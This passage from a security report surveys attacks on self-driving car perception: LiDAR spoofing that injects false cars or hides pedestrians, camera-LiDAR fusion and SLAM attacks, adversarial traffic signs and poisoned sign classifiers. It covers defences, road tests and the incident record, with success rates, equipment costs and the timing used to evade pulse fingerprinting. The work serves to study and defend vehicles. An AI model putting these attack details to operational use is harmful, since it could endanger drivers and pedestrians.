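Retraining on examples of the attack helped only a little. The researchers added false cars to the training scans, and the attack's success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN. Accuracy on the hardest real cars, which include heavily obscured ones, fell by more than 10%. A detector that learns to ignore sparse groups of points will also miss some real vehicles.

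### Checks on occlusion and free space

A solid car blocks laser pulses, while a sparse group of false points leaves most of them free to travel on. The same study uses this difference in a defence called CARLO, which examines each box that the detector draws around an object. It computes two ratios:

f = empty cells inside the box / all cells inside the box

g = returns from behind the box / all returns in the directions that the box covers

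A cell counts as empty if a pulse passed through it. Suppose the sensor records 500 returns in the directions that a box covers. With a real car, 450 might come from the car and 50 from behind it, through its windows and around its edges, so g, the share of returns from behind the box, is 10%. With a false car of 60 points, the other 440 returns come from behind the box, so g is 88%.

The ratio f separates real from false cars more reliably than g, but it takes about 100 milliseconds per object to compute, compared with 5 for g. CARLO therefore uses g to settle the clear cases and computes f only for the rest. CARLO reduced the attack's average success rate to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the objects it rejected were false, and the few real cars it rejected were all at least 40 metres away.

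The researchers also tested an attack by someone who knows about CARLO and tries to make the detector draw a smaller box, which would contain less empty space. The attack failed because moving or rotating the whole pattern barely changed the size of the box. The researchers acknowledge that others may find stronger attacks.

Their other defence builds the check into the detector. It first scores each point using a view from the sensor's own position, in which a hidden car appears next to whatever hides it. This reduced the attack's average success rate to 2.3%. However, it requires retraining the detector and lowered PointPillars' score on moderately difficult cars from 76.9% to 74.1%.

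### The missing shadow

Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, look for the region behind an object that the laser cannot reach. If a sensor stands at height H, an object of height h whose far side is at distance d casts a shadow of length

d · h / (H − h)

A car 1.5 metres high, with its far side 8 metres from a sensor mounted 1.8 metres above the road, casts a shadow 40 metres long. If the top of an object is higher than the sensor, the shadow has no end, so the software sets a maximum length. In 120 KITTI scans, Hau and colleagues found a shadow behind 597 of 607 real objects.

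Shadow-Catcher counts points in an object's shadow, up to 20 cm above the ground, where a real object should have blocked the returns from the road. Points near the middle of the shadow and close to the object raise the suspicion score most, since stray points are more common at the edges. The method also covers pedestrians and cyclists, for which the researchers consider CARLO unsuitable. A pedestrian in KITTI returns only about 200 points on average, so an attacker can imitate one more completely than a car.

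In tests with 600 false cars, pedestrians and cyclists, Hau and colleagues detected 94% of the false objects and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the real ones. If these errors were independent, a scan with ten real objects would have about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. Most false alarms occurred when a larger object stood behind the real one and returned points from inside its shadow. A further classifier that examines how the points in a suspicious shadow cluster can correct some of these false alarms.

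An attacker could also try to exploit the defence by adding points to the shadow of a real pedestrian so that the software dismisses the pedestrian as false. This would be more dangerous than an unnecessary stop. Hau and colleagues calculated that an attacker starting from an empty shadow would need at least 200 points to make their classifier do this. They considered 200 the most an attacker could inject.

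### A learned check on parts of the object

*Exorcising "Wraith"* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) argues that real cars vary too much for a simple rule about how many points they should return at each distance. A partly hidden car can be close and still return few points, as a false one does. The paper's defence therefore uses a network trained to judge small parts of an object. It divides the scene into columns one metre square and estimates whether the points in each column belong to a real object, given their distance. If too few of a detected object's columns pass, the software deletes the object. Training requires only ordinary labelled scans, with no examples of attacks.

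Xiao and colleagues tested the method on three detectors and three attacks: a variant of the 2019 optimisation, the black-box attack with sparse cars, and a specially shaped roadside object. It removed at least 70% of the forged cars in most cases, while the best earlier defence removed less than 30% with a similar loss of accuracy. That figure seems to conflict with CARLO's 5.5%, but CARLO's designers tested it mainly on the black-box attack, against which Xiao and colleagues also found it comparatively effective. On untampered scans, the new method raised the detectors' precision on cars by 2.8–7.1% because it also removed some of their ordinary false detections. Xiao and colleagues describe their study of attackers who adapt to the method as preliminary.

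These defences all assume an attacker limited to about 200 points, but later laboratory attacks on the VLP-16 produced more than 6,000. If the sensor keeps one return per pulse, each false point can replace the real return from behind it. A dense false car then leaves a shadow much like a real car's, with few returns from behind it. CARLO's developers accept that no check on the point cloud could distinguish a false car of around 1,500 well-placed points from a real one, and Hau and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. The checks could still be useful for sensors with randomised firing, which scatters the false points, but these tests did not cover that kind of attack.

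### Does a camera solve the problem?

A camera is an obvious remedy because a laser attack on the LiDAR does not put a car in the camera's image. Cao and colleagues suggested sensor fusion for this reason, but noted that it needs most of the sensors to be working correctly.

Hallyburton and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, confirmed that earlier spoofing attacks did not disrupt camera-LiDAR fusion, then designed one that does. A box around a car in a camera image gives the car's direction but only a rough idea of its distance, so the box corresponds to a wedge of space, called a frustum, that widens away from the camera. The attacker places false points inside a real car's frustum, but at a different distance from the camera than the car. The camera and LiDAR then both detect a car in that direction, so they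 appear to agree. All eight detection algorithms in the study were vulnerable, including those that used a camera. Repeating the attack over time also misled the tracking software.

A stricter check, comparing a car's width in the image with its LiDAR distance, might expose some of these false cars. A car 1.8 metres wide covers about 3.4° of the camera's view at 30 metres and 10.3° at 10 metres. If the LiDAR reports a car at 10 metres but the car in the image is only 3.4° wide, the distance is probably wrong. The difference is harder to detect when the false car is close to the real one, or when other traffic hides part of the real one. Fusion still restricts the attacker, who needs a real vehicle in the right direction, though there is often one in traffic.

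### ATLAS: false and missing cars over time

Most of these studies used older detectors that examine one scan at a time. Zhang, Panse and colleagues tested newer detectors on sequences of scans in their benchmark *ATLAS* (June 2026). They altered 195 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from the Waymo Open Dataset, alternating 3.2 seconds of clean data with 3.2 seconds of attack.

For injection, they copied the points of real cars into other scenes, 15–20 metres ahead of the sensor. The false car had 100 to 1,000 points and either stayed still on the road or moved with the target vehicle. For removal, they deleted 90–100% of the points in a sector 10° to 60° wide around a real car, using removal rates that Sato, Suzuki and colleagues had measured on hardware. They also let the attack fail in some scans, as it had with the real equipment.

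The table covers six of the nine detectors. The clean score measures accuracy on unaltered data, from 0 to 100. The other figures are attack success rates, so lower is better. The false car in these tests had 500–1,000 points and stayed in place on the road.

| Detector | Scans used | Clean score | False car detected | Real car missed, 20° sector | Real car missed, 60° sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
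| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet, with camera | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

No detector resisted both attacks. The detectors that were best at finding a real car after its points were removed tended to be the worst at rejecting a false one. The PointPillars version trained on nuScenes had shown the same trade-off between finding sparse cars and rejecting false ones. The wider sector was less effective because it removed 90% of the points instead of all of them, and PTT still found the car half the time. In the black-box attack experiments, the detectors had likewise become easier to fool as their accuracy improved during training.

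LoGoNet was no better than CenterPoint at rejecting false cars, so adding a camera is not enough by itself, even when the false points do not line up with a real car. LoGoNet uses the image to enrich the LiDAR data and does not check whether the two sensors agree. Late fusion might reject more false cars.

Zhang and colleagues counted a detection only if its box overlapped the correct one by at least 70%. If the detector found a real car but placed its box slightly wrong, the car counted as missed, even though the vehicle might still have braked for it. The removal figures may therefore overstate the danger. The rule also excluded false cars with badly placed boxes, so the injection figures may understate the danger.

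### What earlier scans change

Using several scans did not protect the detectors from false cars, because the detectors relied mostly on the newest scan. Zhang and colleagues tested CenterPoint-4f against a removal attack with a 40° sector. The share of real cars it missed rose from zero to about 47% after one attacked scan, and to about 90% once all four scans were affected. When the next scan was clean, the share fell to about 15%, although the other three scans still contained the attack. An attacker must therefore continue the attack to keep a car hidden from such a detector.

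ATLAS did not test a separate tracker, and adding one could change the outcome. Xiao and colleagues describe a common camera-based design, running at 30 frames per second, that accepts a new object after six consecutive detections and drops an old one after 60 missed frames. With those settings, the tracker would accept a false car after only 0.2 seconds and keep a real car for two seconds after detections stopped. ATLAS counts success scan by scan, so a 50% rate could mean a false car that flickers or one that appears continuously for half the time. A tracker would accept the continuous one much more readily.

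Part of the weakness may come from training. Developers often copy labelled cars from one scan into another to give the detector more examples, without checking whether the sensor could have seen them there. Zhang and colleagues point out that this closely resembles an injection attack. To separate the effects of training and memory, they gave PHiM, a single-scan detector, a memory of which areas were occupied. It then missed slightly fewer real cars under removal attacks, but accepted more false cars in five of the six injection settings. They take this as support for the training explanation, though the evidence is indirect because they changed the detector's memory and not its training data.

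### False points added to recorded scans

In most of these tests, researchers used a computer to add false points to recorded scans or delete real ones. This lets them repeat an attack thousands of times under the same conditions, but the results depend on how realistic the added points are. Even when lasers produced the points, as in Cao and colleagues' study, the sensor stood still indoors. On the road, vibration and poor aim could move or remove some of the points, and a sensor that fires two lasers at once could duplicate them. ATLAS accounts for which real points a false car would hide, but it places each false car much more precisely than an attacker could reliably manage. Zhang and colleagues say their ranking of detectors still needs confirmation from experiments with spoofing hardware.

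The car's path in a recorded drive is also fixed, whatever the software detects. If a real car braked for a false obstacle, its distance and angle to the attacker would change, and the attacker would have to adjust.

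## Tests on moving vehicles and production cars, and the incident record

To spoof a moving car, an attacker has to keep a laser on its LiDAR while the distance and angle change. Researchers had hardly tested this before Sato, Suzuki and colleagues did so on a private road. In the earlier laser experiments they list, the fastest target moved at 5 km/h, the longest attack distance was 15 metres, and driving software controlled none of the target vehicles. To find out whether spoofing could endanger an automated car in realistic driving, they tested a fast car driven by a person and a slow vehicle that drove itself.

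### Keeping a laser on a moving LiDAR

At 100 metres, an aiming error of 1° makes the beam miss by about 1.7 metres. Earlier tracking systems looked for the LiDAR in ordinary camera images. When Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tried this, it worked at 5 metres but failed at 10. They switched to an infrared camera, which detects the light a LiDAR has to send out to measure distance. The camera found three LiDAR models at up to 20 metres in at least 90% of attempts, and on the road the system followed the car from about 110 metres.

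A motor turned the equipment from side to side but not up and down, so the method needs a flat, straight road and a known sensor height. The beam also has to be wide enough to allow for small aiming errors. With the car travelling at 60 km/h and 20–30 metres from a pedestrian, the full system removed 97% of the pedestrian's points, compared with 61% for a version with one narrower beam. The spoofing system, built from off-the-shelf parts, cost about $2,300. Laboratory instruments and a laptop added about $11,400, though the researchers say cheaper equipment could replace the most expensive instrument.

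### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

For safety, the pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane, about 10 metres from the spoofing equipment. A driver approached in a car with a LiDAR on its roof at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed. The researchers flooded the sensor with pulses and ran detection software on its data. The table shows the results at 60 km/h for the Livox Horizon, which randomises its firing, and the Hesai AT128, which fingerprints its pulses. The detection rates without an attack come from separate runs.

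| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attack success | Horizon, detected without attack | AT128, attack success | AT128, detected without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

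The attack on the Horizon worked as well at 60 km/h as at 10 km/h. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, plus another 8 metres if its software takes half a second to react. The attack would therefore have to hide the pedestrian until the car was about 28 metres away, and it did so in nearly every scan. A car that relied on this sensor and detector would probably have braked too late.

The AT128 required a different attack. A faster flood gets past more fingerprints but overheats the attacker's laser, so Sato, Suzuki and colleagues sent the fastest pulses only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide, and let the laser cool in between. Indoors, this removed all of the AT128's points in a 20°-wide sector and 96% of the Hesai XT32's. An ordinary flood had removed at most about 20%. Outdoors, the new attack hid a car parked 12 metres from an XT32 in 98% of scans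 over 15 seconds. A car with an XT32 never crashed in earlier simulations, but those used an ordinary flood, so the result does not apply to this attack.

The evidence against fingerprinting is weaker on the road. At 20–30 metres the attack succeeded in 50% of scans, but the detector also missed the pedestrian in 51% of scans without an attack, so the attack had no apparent effect at that distance. Within 10 metres the detector seems to have done better under attack than without it, unless the researchers calculated the two rates differently. They attribute the lower success at short range mainly to their equipment, which sometimes didn't fire because it failed to pick up the LiDAR's light. The attack had a clearer effect at 30–50 metres, where it could delay the start of braking.

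The researchers also injected a false wall, at a fixed place on the road, into the data from a Velodyne VLP-32c, which has neither protection. At 60 km/h, the wall contained about 250 points when the car was 50–60 metres away and about 1,000 at 20–30 metres. An attacker cannot control each point separately on the VLP-32c, but a flat wall does not require that. The researchers say hard braking would be inevitable, but the test did not show this, because a person was driving and they counted points without reporting whether a detector found the wall.

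### Attacks on a vehicle that drove itself

For the second test, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used a PIXKIT, a small development vehicle, with a VLP-32c LiDAR and the open-source driving software Autoware.ai. They put an inflatable car the size of an SUV in its path. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of the inflatable car. When the researchers flooded the LiDAR, the software stayed in its "forward" mode and the vehicle hit the inflatable car at about 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued.

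This is direct evidence that a laser can make driving software cause a collision, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The sensor had no firing randomisation or pulse fingerprinting. The software found obstacles by grouping nearby LiDAR points, without a neural network. The researchers tested at night on a private road and do not report how many attempts they made.

The low speed made the test safer and meant the attacker's aim could change more slowly. But a vehicle at 5 km/h can stop within a fraction of a metre, so the attack has to hide the obstacle almost until contact. At 3 metres, an object 1.9 metres wide covers about 35° of the sensor's view, far more than a pedestrian does at 30 metres. The 5 km/h collision and the 60 km/h sensor test make a high-speed collision plausible, but nobody has demonstrated one.

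A robotaxi would have other sensors. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues doubt that additional LiDARs would help much, because LiDARs with overlapping views interfere with each other and so probably cover separate areas. An attacker could also aim a second device at a second LiDAR. The researchers think cameras and radar might mitigate the attack but would not be enough. They recommend that a car respond cautiously when it detects a flood, for instance by slowing down. They told companies that use LiDAR about the attack before publication. They acknowledge that systems such as Waymo's may have their own protections.

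### False points that move the car on its map

LiDAR spoofing can also make a car miscalculate its own position. Many vehicles track their motion by comparing each LiDAR scan with the previous one and measuring how the surroundings have shifted. This technique, called scan matching, is part of simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which the vehicle builds a map and finds its place on it. If false points shift from scan to scan, the software can register the shift as the car's own motion.

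Fukunaga and Sugawara, in *Random Spoofing Attack against LiDAR-Based Scan Matching SLAM*, studied scattered false points, which an attacker can inject even if the sensor randomises its firing. They measured how many points their laser produced at distances of 5 to 40 metres, then used those numbers in a driving simulation. One second of spoofing tilted the simulated map by 5°, turning a downhill road into an uphill one. The position error kept growing after the attack and reached 5 metres after the car had travelled 125 metres. The simulated car had neither satellite navigation nor motion sensors to correct the error.

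*D-SLAMSpoof* used a false wall or corner that moves steadily towards or away from the LiDAR. The movement between scans has to stay small, because SLAM software rejects points that seem to jump too far. In simulated drives, the attack caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary false wall. In an indoor physical test with a VLP-16 LiDAR on a robot-like rig, the success rate was close to 100%. That figure comes from repeating the calculation 100 times on recorded sensor data with different random starting values, not from 100 separate attacks.

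The defence in *D-SLAMSpoof* compares the LiDAR's estimate of motion with one from motion sensors or wheel rotation, which laser light does not affect. It computes

D = w₁ · E_orientation + w₂ · E_speed

where the two E terms measure the disagreement about direction and speed, and the weights w₁ and w₂ come from earlier simulations. When D exceeds a threshold, the system discards the LiDAR estimate and navigates by the other sensors until the attack ends. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct and it detected 97% of the attack-induced errors.

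The fallback can work only briefly. *D-SLAMSpoof* cites earlier research showing that a position error of 0.29 metres can take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road, and Fukunaga and Sugawara report that even a highly accurate motion sensor drifts by about 2 metres in 30 seconds. The drift would reach 0.29 metres after about 4 seconds if it grew at a constant rate, or after about 11 seconds if it grew with the square of time. Wheel sensors, satellite navigation or a camera that detects lane markings could extend that time.

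### Published sign attacks on four production cars

No published test appears to have put a poisoned sign classifier in a production car. The closest evidence comes from evasion attacks. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial system. Later studies also tested only one vehicle model each, so it was unclear whether their results applied to other cars.

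Wang and colleagues tested four of the following five cars, but do not reveal which one they left out: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector, and computed each sticker pattern on two publicly available detectors. They drove each car past stop signs or 25 mph speed-limit signs at 5 mph (8 km/h), three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

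| Car | Signs it recognises | Attack combinations that worked | Remembered a sign for 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop and speed limit | 2 of 12 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked, whereas the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks transferred to other models. Both successful attacks involved stop signs and worked in all three runs on the same car, but failed on the others.

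The last column shows the results of a separate test. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for 1 to 3 seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three cars still responded as if the sign were there, long after ordinary tracking would have dropped it.

Such a memory makes a sign harder to hide, because a single correct reading can be enough for the car to remember it. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If an attack has the same chance x of succeeding in each stretch, independently of the others, then

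chance of hiding a real sign = x^m

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With x at 50% and five stretches, the chance of hiding a real sign is about 3%, and the chance of making a false one appear is about 97%. The researchers applied a more detailed version of the formula to the three hiding attacks, this time against the models the attacks were designed for. Average success per frame was 57%, 87% and 48%. Allowing for memory reduced these figures to 7%, 45% and 5%.

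Memory does not fully explain the results on the road. C1 resisted all six attacks without such memory, and C2, the only car that any attack fooled, had it. The low test speed may also have made the attacks less likely to succeed. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph but only about 2 seconds at 30 mph. If each stretch lasts a second and x is 80%, the formula gives a 5.5% chance of hiding the sign at 5 mph and 64% at 30 mph. Real stretches are not independent, so the difference would probably be smaller, but tests at 5 mph may still understate the danger at normal speeds.

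In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like advertisements or street art but that detectors read as signs. They tested the pictures on two production cars, clearing each car's memory between runs, and the cars registered a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign in 97% of runs. They did not test false stop signs on these cars. In outdoor tests on a detector, the false stop signs succeeded 85% of the time on sunny days but 48% at night. In a driving simulator, the car stopped in all ten runs.

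### What carries over to a poisoned classifier

A car's memory stores whatever the classifier outputs, so it would also affect an attack that poisons the classifier. Suppose the trigger is a turquoise wall and the classifier misreads a stop sign in 95% of the stretches where the wall is behind it. With five such stretches, the formula gives a 77% chance that the car never reads the sign correctly. But if the sign first appears against the sky and the wall comes into view behind it later, the car may already have memorised the correct reading. A colour trigger therefore has to be present from the moment the sign becomes readable.

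The 6.7% success rate does not apply to poisoning, because Wang and colleagues computed their stickers on other models and relied on the cars' software making the same mistakes. A successful poisoner has put the fault into the car's own classifier, so the attack does not need to transfer from another model.

Unlike a hiding attack, the stop-sign attack makes the car report a different sign. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but explain that the result would depend on how the car's memory handles conflicting readings. If the car keeps its first reading, an early error could persist after the trigger colour has left the view. If a later reading can replace an earlier one, the last part of the approach matters most for a speed-limit sign. For a stop sign, the car might display the right and wrong signs together or alternately. Memory would most help a backdoor that makes other signs look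 like stop signs, since one misreading could be enough to cause an unnecessary stop.

These tests also measured what the cars displayed, and the driver could still see the stop sign. A robotaxi has no driver to correct the error, but it may have a map that includes the sign. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the brands they tested combine camera readings with maps.

### From a false perception to a collision

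The end-to-end survey by Zhang and colleagues traces what else has to go wrong before a sensor attack affects a vehicle's motion. It has a graph for each type of attack in 121 papers, starting with the attack and ending with a physical result, such as braking or a collision. Each link between two errors has a condition that must hold for the first error to lead to the second. Two experts drew the graphs independently and resolved their differences, and 15 other researchers gave feedback.

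Two conditions are how long the error lasts and whether the false data outweigh data from the other sensors. The survey does not treat an attack as continuous if it works in fewer than 90% of frames, although object tracking can bridge the frames where it fails. The table adapts the survey's conditions to the attacks in this report. Its last row goes beyond the survey for the misread sign and the false obstacle, whose paths end at a traffic violation and at braking, respectively.

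| Condition | Stop sign misread | False obstacle | Real obstacle missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Throughout the approach | Several scans, which tracking can join up | Until it is too late to brake |
| Other information | No map entry corrects the error | LiDAR outweighs the other sensors | LiDAR outweighs the other sensors |
| Situation | Nothing else makes the car stop | The object seems close and in the car's path | The object is close and in the car's path |
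| Direct result | The car enters the junction without stopping | The car brakes | The car does not brake |
| What a collision also requires | Another road user is in the way, and neither avoids the other | A following vehicle cannot stop in time | Nobody intervenes and the object does not move away |

Failing to detect an obstacle leads most directly to a collision, because the obstacle is already in the car's path. If the car misreads a stop sign, its obstacle detection still works and may make it brake for crossing traffic. That protection is weaker at a junction where buildings hide the other road until the last moment.

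When a car brakes for a false obstacle, the outcome depends on the vehicle behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 60 km/h and can brake equally hard, and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The second car travels 25 metres in that time. If it is following one second behind, the gap is about 17 metres and it will hit the first car. With a two-second gap, it will stop with about 8 metres to spare.

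The survey covers driving systems made of separate modules and leaves out those in which a single network turns sensor data into driving commands. Such a network may not produce a separate sign reading or obstacle list for another module to check, so the conditions above may not apply.

### The incident record

Researchers carried out all the attacks described above. Their work includes no confirmed case of anyone maliciously spoofing a car's LiDAR on a public road, or of a car misreading a stop sign because someone had poisoned its training data, but they were not searching for such incidents. Ruling out past attacks would require a systematic search of crash databases, recall notices and news reports, and even that could miss cases where nobody identified the cause.

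Ordinary failures can look like attacks. In the 60 km/h tests, the detector using the AT128 missed a pedestrian in about half of the untampered scans between 10 and 40 metres. An investigator who had only a record of the missed detections could not tell this fault from a removal attack. Laser light from another source does not prove an attack either, because LiDARs can interfere with one another. A classifier may also misread a stop sign because the sign is faded, the light is poor, or the classifier learned a misleading colour cue from untampered data.

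To confirm a spoofing attack, investigators would need the LiDAR data and evidence of a deliberate source, such as the spoofing equipment or the same false pattern recorded by several cars passing one place. To confirm poisoning, they would need to trace the error to training examples and show that someone altered them on purpose. A recall notice might list only the software's failure to recognise a stop sign, without showing whether an attack caused it.

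The value of an empty record depends on how likely people are to recognise an attack and make it public. If ten independent attacks had taken place and each had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance that none did would be about 0.1%. If each had a 2% chance, it would be about 82%. A thorough search that found nothing would therefore be good evidence against frequent spoofing that makes cars brake or crash in view of witnesses, but weak evidence against a few brief attacks on cars that did not save their LiDAR scans.

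An empty incident record would be even weaker evidence against poisoning. A fleet may never encounter a rare trigger colour behind a stop sign, or retraining may remove the fault first. If the trigger did appear, many cars could make the same mistake at the same junction. That would make the fault easier to notice, but the developer might correct it as an ordinary software error. An empty record also would not show that existing defences work, since attackers may have had no reason to try when removing a sign is easier.
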